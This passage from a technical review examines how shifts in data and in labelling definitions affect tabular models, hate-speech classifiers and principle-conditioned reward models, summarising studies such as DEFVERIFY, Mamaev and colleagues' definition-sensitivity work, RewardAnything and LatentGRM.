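The line fits well only in the last two rows, where changes in the inputs caused most of the drop. Liu and colleagues constructed the shift in the last row by oversampling younger people in training and older people in the target, because few of their natural shifts were of this kind. Among the other five pairs, the fit does not consistently weaken as the share due to P(Y|X) rises, and the taxi data has both the largest share and the best fit. Still, one would expect a weaker relationship when the labelling rule changes, since a model that learns the source rule more exactly may gain or lose accuracy under a different one.

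*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found more support for the old pattern, with a roughly linear trend between the two accuracies over a range of tabular tasks. The results may be compatible, because a correlation over many tasks can arise partly from some tasks being easier than others in both settings, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line to each pair.

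### Hidden variables

"An income above $50,000" has the same definition in California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data because the rows omit something important, such as local economic conditions. *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one-bedroom flats, whose average rent was $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If the data omit the city, two identical rows can have very different rents.

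Let c stand for the missing variable. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,c) P(c|X), summed over the values of c

and P(Y|X) can change because P(c|X) does, even if P(Y|X,c) stays the same. Suppose that among people with identical records, 80% of those with a degree have a job and 40% of those without one do, in every state. Where 20% have a degree, 48% of the whole group have a job, and a model that doesn't know about degrees should predict "not employed". Where 40% have one, the figure is 56% and the best prediction is "employed".

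Cai and colleagues deliberately created this situation by leaving education out of the employment data. Their model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The labelling-rule term accounted for a substantial part of the drop. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The definition of employment was the same throughout, so a large labelling-rule term is not evidence of a redrawn boundary.

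The choice of features can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues also examined a method that classifies land use in satellite images by learning features that look alike in training and target data. The method reduced the part of the accuracy drop due to changes in the features, but the relationship between features and labels became less stable, and the model was no more accurate on the target images than one trained in the ordinary way.

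If officials lowered the income threshold from $50,000 to $40,000, P(Y|X) would change without any missing variable, and the officials would already know the cause. They could apply both thresholds to the same people, which would make P, Q and S identical. The labelling-rule term would then be the error rate under the new threshold minus the error rate under the old one, and calculating it would require no weights or assumption about overlap.

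When no change to the definition has been stated, the cause is hard to establish from data. If adding a variable makes the labelling-rule term disappear, that is good evidence that the variable was missing. If the term remains, the definition may have changed, or another variable may be missing. Liu and colleagues narrow the search by fitting one model to each rule on the shared distribution and finding where the two models disagree most. For California and Puerto Rico, they disagreed most about college-educated people in business and educational jobs. On the forum, the same procedure might single out satire, which would give the developers a good reason to check whether the definition had changed.

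Liu and colleagues expect such shifts to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. This is reasonable as long as the labellers keep to one definition. The parody's correct label changes when the forum's definition does, even though the parody contains everything a moderator needs to judge it under either definition.

### Adapting with a few new labels

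When the missing variable is unknown, developers can collect a few labels in the new place. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 7,650 pairs of US states, with three census tasks and 261,000 model configurations. The researchers wrote each row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", used a language model to convert the text into an embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers), and trained a small neural network on the embeddings.

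The networks' F1 scores combine the share of a category's members that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. On the 500 pairs per task with the largest changes in P(Y|X), using embeddings instead of the original columns raised the average score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for changes of address, but lowered it for public insurance. Further training on 32 labelled examples from the target state then added 5.4 points for public insurance, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs in that task. Adding descriptions of each state's economy from Wikipedia helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

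Even the networks without this further training benefited from target-state data, because Zeng and colleagues used another 32 labelled examples from that state to choose the settings. On two tasks, using half of the 64 labels for further training and half for choosing settings worked clearly better than using all 64 for choosing settings, but on income it was only marginally better.

An embedding computed from a person's row of data contains no new facts about that person. If it preserves everything in the row, P(Y|X) changes exactly as much as it does with the original row. This counts against Zeng and colleagues' conjecture that embeddings reduce the change in P(Y|X) because the language model contains a lot of knowledge about the world. Embeddings more likely help by making the new rule easier to learn from a few examples, which would also explain why the 32 labels helped most where the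 rule had changed most.

### Measuring the change itself

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) proposes a measure called CJSD, based on two classifiers that distinguish old data from new. One uses only the inputs and the other also uses the labels, so better performance by the second suggests that the labelling rule has changed. On 202 pairs of datasets, CJSD ranked every pair with a changed rule above every pair in which only the inputs had changed. Several rival measures ordered the pairs correctly only about 80% of the time. CJSD's estimates tend to be too low, so it is better at detecting a changed rule than at measuring the size of the change.

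The method in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* is meant to work even when the training and target inputs do not overlap. Its algorithm, DataShifts, uses optimal transport to pair training inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between paired inputs is small. The average distance between paired inputs, with a small adjustment, measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their label distributions measures concept shift. Together, the two measures give an upper limit on the model's error on the target data.

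This definition always gives an answer, but it can mislead about the labelling rule. In BREEDS, the nearest partner for a papillon might be a tiger cat from the training half. Their labels differ, so the pair would add to the measured concept shift even though the rule is fixed. CJSD can instead miss a change in the rule. If the half a photograph came from can be identified from the inputs alone, the labels add no information, and CJSD is zero whether or not the rule changed. Oda's monitor is the most informative of the three because it reports "incomparable" in such cases.

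Noisy labels cause a further error in DataShifts. The algorithm should compare the label distributions of paired examples, but it usually has only one label per example, so it compares those labels instead. Suppose 70% of moderators would call a certain kind of message harassment, both before and after some date. The rule hasn't changed, but two randomly chosen verdicts would differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so DataShifts would report a concept shift of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. More data would not reduce this bias.

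The paper proves that the bias is zero if each input has only one possible label. Otherwise it is at most √I_P + √I_Q, where I_P and I_Q are the smallest average squared errors any predictor could achieve on the training and target data. In the moderators' case both are 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the limit is about 0.92, which rules out very little.

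## Do harm classifiers apply their own definitions? Studies from 2024 to 2026

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote the hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed the category "hateful conduct" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The new rules allowed some posts that the old rules prohibited, so this was a redrawn boundary, like the forum's satire exemption.

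### What Meta changed

The table compares the rules Meta adopted in February 2024 with the rewritten rules on its *Hateful Conduct* page, which also marks the deletions and additions.

| Kind of statement | February 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
| Calls to keep women out of military, police or teaching jobs | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
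| The same calls about gay people, on religious grounds | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
| Calls to keep one sex out of certain toilets, sports or schools | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
| "I hate" or "I despise" a protected group | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| Claims that a protected group does not exist | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| Comparisons of Black people to farm equipment | Prohibited | Prohibited |

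The clearest cases are those the new rules explicitly permit. Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill, while blackface and Holocaust denial remain prohibited. A post calling gay people mentally ill therefore forms a boundary pair, since the old rules prohibited it and the new rules allow it.

The deletions are harder to interpret. The new rules no longer give "I hate" and "I despise" as examples of contempt, but their introduction still lists expressions of contempt among the things Meta removes. The Independent pointed out that the public document only summarises the more detailed rules that moderators enforce, which Meta usually keeps secret. A deletion therefore does not prove that moderators now allow the statement. Other edits only moved text. For example, Meta moved the farm equipment comparison from one list of prohibited statements to another. A benchmark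 that treated every edited line as a changed label would contain many wrong answers.

### Comparing a classifier with its dataset's definition

A classifier's mistakes under new rules are hard to interpret if it never applied the old ones. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) proposed a way to check whether hate speech classifiers apply their own definitions.

1. Break the dataset's definition into components, such as which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups like men and white people count, how the text refers to the group, and what it might incite. Mark each component as included, excluded or not mentioned.
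2. Train a model on the dataset and test it on simple sentences that represent each component. Where the definition settles the answer, expect an accuracy of around 80% or more.
3. Where the model falls short, search the training data for relevant examples and check how many there are and how annotators labelled them.

Most of the test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate speech classifiers. Khurana and colleagues tagged each sentence with its components so they could match the correct labels to each dataset's definition. An attack on men, for example, is hate speech under some definitions but not others.

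Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to six English datasets and trained two language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each. Accuracy was much lower on the test sentences than on each dataset's own test data. Models trained on the HateXplain dataset missed most of the hate speech. The Davidson dataset's definition covers violence, hatred and insults to groups, but models trained on that dataset did well only on violence. The most successful models were trained on DynaHate, a set of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The table shows three gaps that the researchers traced to the training data.

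| Dataset | Definition | Error | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy | Includes racism | Missed or misnamed much of it | Only 64 examples contained "black", 11 of them labelled racist |
| DynaHate | Excludes attacks on white people | Labelled them hate speech | 746 of 1,140 examples containing "white" were labelled hate, and many expressed white superiority |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Includes attacks on men | Missed them | One example calling men trash was labelled hate, but two others were not |

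The Talat and Hovy dataset has too few examples of what its definition covers. In DynaHate, the word "white" may have become a proxy for white supremacism. In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators gave different labels to nearly identical statements. The definition can also cause the problem. Davidson's definition names no target groups, so no result for a particular group would count as a departure from it.

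Some of the errors came from the categories the models had to choose from. The Davidson dataset has a third category, "offensive", which contains 77% of its examples. When Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive or abusive category from the three datasets that had one, accuracy rose on most components. The models had apparently labelled some of the hate speech as merely offensive or abusive.

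A keyword search can suggest a cause, but confirming it would require retraining the model on corrected data. The short artificial sentences also differ in style from the tweets in several of the datasets, so some failures may come from covariate shift rather than a misunderstood definition. Models trained on the Talat and Hovy data correctly ignored attacks on groups that the definition excludes, but this is weak evidence that they learned the definition, because a model that misses most hate speech would also ignore those attacks.

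### Supplying the definition in the prompt

The models in these tests had to infer the definition from labelled examples, but a language model can receive it along with the post.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested how much this helps in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They identified 14 elements in 20 existing definitions, including the target, the possible consequences and exceptions for merely offensive content. They then built new definitions from standard phrases, so that any two definitions differed only in their elements. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hate speech and for other content, first with no definition and then with the dataset's own definition.

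| Model | HateCheck | DynaHate | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.9 → 74.2 |
| Mistral | 78.6 → 75.1 | 56.1 → 53.8 | 79.1 → 77.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 62.4 | 74.2 → 74.8 |

The dataset's own definition raised the score in four cases and lowered it in five. In all nine, the model did better with some other definition or with none. But the content of a definition affected the answers. With no definition, Mistral mislabelled 35% of HateCheck's misleading harmless cases, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. This fell to 23% with a definition that made an exception for offensive but non-hateful content, and to 28% with one that mentioned implicit hate instead.

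Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos reported similarly mixed results in *To Jev or Not?* (October 2026). They tested six configurations of "structured decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers, and CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies. They ran each on four datasets, with and without the dataset's definition in the prompt, which gave 28 comparisons. The definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 comparisons, reduced it in 8, and had no clear effect in 12. CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

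The overall scores hid many changes in individual predictions. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions in each of the six decision-model configurations. One of them, based on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, changed its answer on 21% of the DynaHate texts, fixing errors on 7% of all the texts and making new ones on 14%. A smaller version changed almost a fifth of its answers, but its macro-F1 moved by less than one point.

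Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the definitions improved the score in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The separate answers show which criterion produced a verdict, but without correct labels for each criterion, nobody can tell which answer was wrong.

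All these scores measure agreement with annotators, which can fall when a model follows the definition more closely. Suppose the annotators' labels contradicted their own definition on 100 of 1,000 posts. Without the definition, a model matches the labels on 850 of the other 900 posts and on 60 of these 100, so it agrees with the annotators on 91% of posts and with the definition on 89%. If the model then receives the definition and applies it perfectly, it agrees with the annotators on only 90%.

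Counting how many answers change when the definition changes requires no labels, but the count is hard to interpret. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 three definitions of hate speech. Any two definitions produced different answers on only 48 to 54 of 500 posts. They concluded that the models relied more on their own knowledge than on the definition alone. But the definitions may agree on most of the other posts, in which case the answers should not have changed.

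### Separating the definition from its wording

A model may also change its answers just because the prompt is worded differently. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (November 2026) controlled for this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 the same texts with competing definitions, and the models could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". They measured how often a model's answer changed with the definition, which they call definition sensitivity. They then repeated the comparison with paraphrases of a single definition to get a "paraphrase floor".

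| Concept | Answers that differed between definitions | Answers that differed between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

The ranges cover the three models. In every model and for every concept, changing the definition altered more answers than rewording it, so the models did respond to the rules themselves. The size of the effect depends heavily on the texts. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination but drew the hate speech texts at random. No model counted more than 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so changing the definition could alter few answers. The 61% for fake news is also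 misleading, because Sonnet often gave a whole batch of 50 texts the same label, and that label could change when the batch ran again.

### A consistency check that needs no correct labels

Definition sensitivity shows that a definition has an effect, but not that the effect is right. Two of the assassination definitions allow a further check. The Global Terrorism Database counts failed attempts as assassinations, and a stricter version adds the requirement that the target dies. The definitions are nested, because any text that meets the stricter one must also meet the looser one. The check is therefore

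consistency = (texts included under both definitions) / (texts included under the stricter definition)

and a model that applies both definitions correctly scores 100%. The three models scored between 90.4% and 95.5%. In the remaining cases, at least one of the model's two answers must be wrong, and nobody had to read the texts to establish this. Boundary-pair scores for guardrails, in contrast, require a correct label under each definition.

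A model that ignores the definition and gives the same answers both times scores 100% on this check. So does one that counts a failed attempt as an assassination under both definitions, although this violates the stricter one. The check is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the definitions change the model's answers. Here they changed the answers on 19.5% to 29.2% of the texts, and all three models correctly changed their answer for a report about a government minister who survived a stabbing.

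The models that Mamaev and colleagues tested seem to have understood the rules but applied them unreliably to particular texts. They answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the protest and assassination definitions correctly. In a small rerun of the assassination prompt, however, Sonnet changed 12.2% of its answers.

The forum could use this check after exempting satire, because everything that counts as harassment under the new definition also counted under the old one. The check would not work for Meta's rewrite as a whole, because the new rules may prohibit some statements that the old ones allowed. Meta mostly narrowed the category, but it also added calls to imprison a protected group to its list of prohibited statements. A tester could still apply the check to a single change, such as the permission to allege mental illness.

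Mamaev and colleagues also tested a real revision. In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes and strikers' pickets. With the new definition, Gemma changed 264 of 3,249 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. Sonnet changed 309 from "include" to "exclude" and 14 the other way, yet the number of texts it included fell by only about 55. About 240 more texts must therefore have moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than the reverse, which should not happen when a definition only becomes narrower.

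### New words and new datasets

A classifier can also begin to fail because people's language changes, even if the definition stays the same. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for this. One experiment used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one term with a recently coined synonym. Both sentences should get the same label, so this tests covariate shift.

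Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4%. Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, changed its answer on 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1. As with the nested definitions, consistency alone proves little, since some models were perfectly consistent only because they gave every sentence the same label.

The other experiment measured performance on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hate speech and better at recognising harmless posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models relied on outdated associations, such as reading "gammon" as ham when it had become a political insult. They also acknowledge that the data do not separate changes in language from changes in what people consider offensive.

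A simpler cause, the growing share of harmless posts in the data, probably explains much of the trend. FLAN-T5-small scored zero on the hateful label every year, as it would if it called every post harmless. Its F1 score for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that their share of the data grew from about 50% to 71%. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over the same period. If its error rates on hateful and harmless posts had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in balance alone would have lowered the score to about 0.64. The change in balance could therefore account for most of the decline without any change in language or definitions.

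Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that a model's rank on four standard hate speech benchmarks did not predict its rank in these two experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and all eight confidence intervals included zero. These results give no reason to treat benchmark scores as evidence of robustness, but with only 20 models, they also don't show that better scores go with worse performance on new language.

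*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines several drift detectors with a method for updating the classifier. One of its experiments moved the classifier from Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, to DynaHate, whose labels mark hate speech. This changed the texts, the annotators and the definition all at once. A crude insult unrelated to any group, for example, can be toxic without being hate speech.

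After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains part of the classifier on selected recent labelled examples. Of these, 60% are toxic texts that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% are harmless texts that it is likely to flag, and 15% are uncertain cases. On DynaHate, the update raised the share of toxic texts that the classifier found from 71% to 85%. This is good evidence that the selected examples help, but their labels came from the new dataset, so the classifier could have learned new vocabulary, a new definition or both. In a second experiment, which moved from earlier to later comments within one dataset, Civil Comments, the share rose from 84.5% to 87.8%.

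### Whether the labels follow the definition

A model may also disagree with a dataset's labels because the annotators applied the written definition inconsistently. Khurana and colleagues found the conflicting labels for "men are trash", and they cite earlier work that found inconsistent labels in the Talat and Hovy, Davidson and Founta datasets. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so nobody outside the project can check whether annotators followed them. Paschalides and colleagues had to use Davidson's definition for their tests on HateXplain.

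Poor labels do not seem to be the whole explanation. If they were, a definition should help most where the labels follow it closely. The model based on Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.3 points on HateXplain from the borrowed definition but lost 7.2 points on DynaHate, which has published annotation guidelines. HateCheck should have especially reliable labels because its creators wrote each case to test a particular point, yet its own definition lowered the scores of both Llama 3 and Mistral. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had already seen HateCheck in training, which could have inflated its score without the definition.

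The test with nested definitions is stronger evidence that annotators are not the only cause of the disagreement, because it used no human labels and the models' answers were still inconsistent on 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts they included under the stricter definition. But the test concerned assassinations, and nobody has shown that the rate is similar for hate speech. Most hate speech datasets also lack the records needed to measure how much of the disagreement comes from annotators. Khurana and colleagues note that many publish neither their guidelines nor each annotator's labels.

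## Reward models and changed criteria, 2025 to 2026

A conventional reward model scores answers by whatever standard it learned in training. A developer can put a new definition of hate speech in a language model's prompt, but the reward model has no comparable input for a new definition of a good answer.

### Scores without a stated criterion

Developers usually turn people's choices between pairs of responses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

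P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one).

The annotators' standard affects which response is labeled "preferred", but it isn't an input to the reward model r(x, y). If the standard changes but the prompt and responses don't, the scores stay the same. A developer could write the new standard into the prompt, but a reward model whose training prompts never contained such instructions was not trained to use them.

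Training on a mixture of standards doesn't solve the problem. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and the alternative is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 when 70% prefer A and zero when they are evenly split. A sharp disagreement between two groups therefore produces the same scores as near-indifference among everyone.

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of who created Superman. One names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and gives the year 1938 in a single sentence. The other adds the comic in which the character first appeared, its publisher and the character's later popularity. A scorer would need to prefer the short answer under "be brief" and the detailed one under "be thorough".

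Suppose a scorer's general preferences favour the detailed answer by 1 point. The criterion "be thorough" raises this gap by c points, and "be brief" lowers it by c points.

| Scorer | c | Gap under "be thorough" | Gap under "be brief" | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 of 2 |
| Responds weakly to the criterion | 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Follows the criterion | 2 | +3 | −1 | 2 of 2 |

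The fixed scorer gets one verdict right whichever answer it favours, as the error identity for two labelling rules implies. The weakly responsive scorer moves in the right direction but still picks the detailed answer under both criteria, so counting only correct verdicts does not distinguish it from the fixed scorer. A scorer gets both verdicts right only if c is larger than the general preference. Measuring only the direction of movement does not distinguish such a scorer from the weakly responsive one.

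### Transfer between preference datasets

A scorer trained on one dataset may do badly on another, even when both are meant to measure helpfulness. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), using three datasets of preferences for helpful responses and three for harmless ones. Their main subject was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. For comparison, they also trained the stronger models on the datasets' own labels, and the table shows how often one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the preferred response.

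| Training data | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.6 points less accurate than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all six datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen, training on a different dataset from the same category lowered accuracy by an average of 5.22 points.

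In the full results, the average loss is 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, models did better if they had trained on either of the other two than if they had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Llama scored 96.5% there after training on the RAIL dataset and 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The quality of the training data must therefore matter, as well as its similarity to the test.

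Weak labels caused a smaller additional loss. A small Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was 74.0% accurate on that dataset and 53.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, little better than guessing. The 8B model trained on its labels scored 75.7% and 54.4% on the same datasets. Le and colleagues report such results as gains over the weak teacher. Their Net Transfer Score is the gain on the new dataset minus any loss on the original one. For example, the SEAM method gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

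Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalises changes to the model's internal representation of responses, for reasons similar to those in Kumar and colleagues' work on distorted image features. On Anthropic Helpful, it was 8.19 points more accurate than the teacher but still reached only 61.2%. The model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels did no better, so most of the remaining shortfall comes from differences between the two datasets. With Qwen, ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below the teacher on the same transfer.

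Le and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the datasets vary together and that their experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word pieces) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels were also collected differently. Anthropic asked people to choose between two responses, HelpSteer3 collected graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback used GPT-4's ratings on several dimensions. Longer prompts are a covariate shift, while a different annotation standard is a concept shift. Measuring the effect of the standard would require two groups of annotators to label the same responses, each group using a different standard.

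### Stating the criterion as a principle

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the criterion an input to the reward model. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic or style of a response, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. They used 150 to train the model, also called RewardAnything, and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

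1. Combine the 50 principles with prompts from an existing benchmark that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.
2. Ask ten language models to answer each prompt in a way that follows the principle.
3. Have four other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score and rank the answers. Find the longest run of answers from one judge's ranking whose order at least three judges support, then add the remaining answers at the end.
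4. Show each ranking to two people and keep it only if both consider it valid.

The result was 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The two people agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 74% from these two figures, because both people accepted most of the rankings. They also judged existing rankings, and a ranking is easier to accept than to produce independently.

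RewardAnything is built on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. It takes the principle, the prompt and all the answers as input, writes out its reasoning, then gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Its training rewarded rankings that matched the judges' consensus. The table shows the share of pairs each model ordered correctly.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Conventional reward model | 63.0% |
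| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Conventional reward model | 64.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | General language model | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General language model | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained to follow principles | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything-8B, principles removed | Trained and tested without them | 67.4% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped set the correct answers, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own judgments. RewardAnything also learned from rankings by the same four judges, although under different principles.

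In the last row, a model that was never given a principle still ordered 67.4% of the pairs correctly, so a model can get much of a high score on RABench without following the stated criterion. Yu and colleagues generated new answers for each principle. If they had used the same two answers under opposite principles, any scorer that ignored the principle would have got exactly 50%. With new answers, judging general quality helps, because a stronger language model will often both write a better answer and follow the principle more closely. The answers can also reveal the principle. If all ten contain jokes, the principle probably asked for humour.

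RewardAnything's 14.5-point advantage over the version without principles is good evidence that it uses them, but doesn't show how often it would reverse a verdict. In one published example, the principle calls for "gentle teasing" and the user wants to know how to steal a PlayStation. The model gave 1 point to a serious refusal and 2 points to a playful reply that began to list tools for the theft. It then ranked the refusal above the playful reply, contradicting its own scores.

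Yu and colleagues came closer to a matched test with a different benchmark, RM-Bench, whose hard section pairs correct, concise answers with incorrect, detailed ones. They kept these answers and changed only the principle given to RewardAnything. Its accuracy was 82.5% when instructed to consider only correctness, 81.6% when instructed to use length only to break ties, and notably lower when instructed to value correctness and length equally. They also found that merely listing "accurate and detailed" as objectives could work less well than a general instruction to prefer good responses. Accuracy improved when the principle explained how to settle conflicts between accuracy and detail.

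*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests principle-following with PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled samples. In each sample, one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't, and all three annotators agreed on both judgments. A model that compares the two responses directly must choose the right one in both orders, so always choosing the first response fails. These labels are more trustworthy than a consensus of language models, but the principles all describe ordinary faults, such as missing information, repetition and awkward phrasing. A scorer with a fixed preference for well-written, complete answers could therefore do well without using the principles. A pair might appear under two principles that favour different responses, if one response omits something and the other repeats itself, but the benchmark doesn't select for such pairs.

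### Editing one criterion in a rubric

Yuan and colleagues tested LatentGRM, a reward model that compares two responses using a rubric, or list of criteria. They changed one line of the rubric and kept the responses the same. Before giving a verdict, LatentGRM produces a sequence of about 70 lists of numbers, which its developers call a latent trajectory. Similar models instead write an assessment of several hundred tokens.

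The researchers sampled 400 pairs of responses and used three rubrics for each pair: the original, a paraphrase that reworded one criterion without changing its meaning, and a version that changed that criterion to favour a particular response. For the Superman question, the original criterion was that the answer be concise, the paraphrase that it be brief, and the changed version that it give thorough detail. A language model, GLM-5.2, wrote the edits. In a separate session, it checked them and worked out which response the change should favour. The researchers kept a pair only if the two sessions agreed, which left 398. GLM-5.2 had no access to the benchmark's correct answers or LatentGRM's verdicts. LatentGRM judged each pair with the responses in both orders.

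The outcome was the change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that LatentGRM chooses the favoured response. Log-odds are on the same scale as the score gaps in the Superman table. When the criterion changes from "be brief" to "be thorough", log-odds rise by 1 for the weakly responsive scorer and by 4 for the one that follows the criterion. Changing the criterion raised LatentGRM's log-odds by an average of 4.58, enough to move a probability of 50% to 99%. The paraphrase had a much smaller average effect by the later part of the trajectory.

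The direction and size of this change are strong evidence that LatentGRM responds to the meaning of the criterion, but they don't show how many verdicts changed. If LatentGRM had given the other response a 99.9% chance of winning, a shift of 4.58 would raise the favoured response's chance from 0.1% to only about 9%. Not every verdict should have changed, because the rest of the rubric might still favour the other response. Yuan and colleagues established which response each edit should help, but not which should win overall.

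The paraphrase control also has a weakness, because it averages shifts towards the favoured response with shifts away from it. Large but unsystematic effects of wording could therefore cancel out. Mamaev and colleagues' paraphrase floor avoided this by counting every answer that changed. The small average here rules out a consistent shift in one direction from rewording, but individual verdicts might still depend on the exact words.

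In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original rubric in the prompt but replaced LatentGRM's trajectory with the one it had produced under the changed rubric. The log-odds still moved by 2.75 towards the favoured response. The trajectory therefore carries information about the criterion, and the effect does not depend entirely on LatentGRM rereading the rubric when it gives its verdict.

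### Reversing the preferences shown as examples

A user's criterion may not be written down, so personalised reward models try to infer it from the user's earlier choices, often by including a few of them in the prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether such models' judgments depend on which response the user chose. Højmark and colleagues had reversed a model's beliefs about its grader to find out what it was optimising for, and this test does something similar with a user's tastes.

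The users were simulated. In the simplest dataset, UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other type always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds two more types, and PersonalLLM creates users by combining ten reward models with different weights. The reward model is given four earlier choices and has to predict which of two new responses the user prefers.

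An ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer, which doesn't receive the earlier choices, averaged 49.88% on the 832 test cases in UF-P-2. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs, whereas independent guesses would vary by about 1.7. Both results would be expected if nearly every pair of responses appears once for each type of user, with opposite labels, because a fixed scorer would then be right on exactly half of those cases, whatever it had learned.

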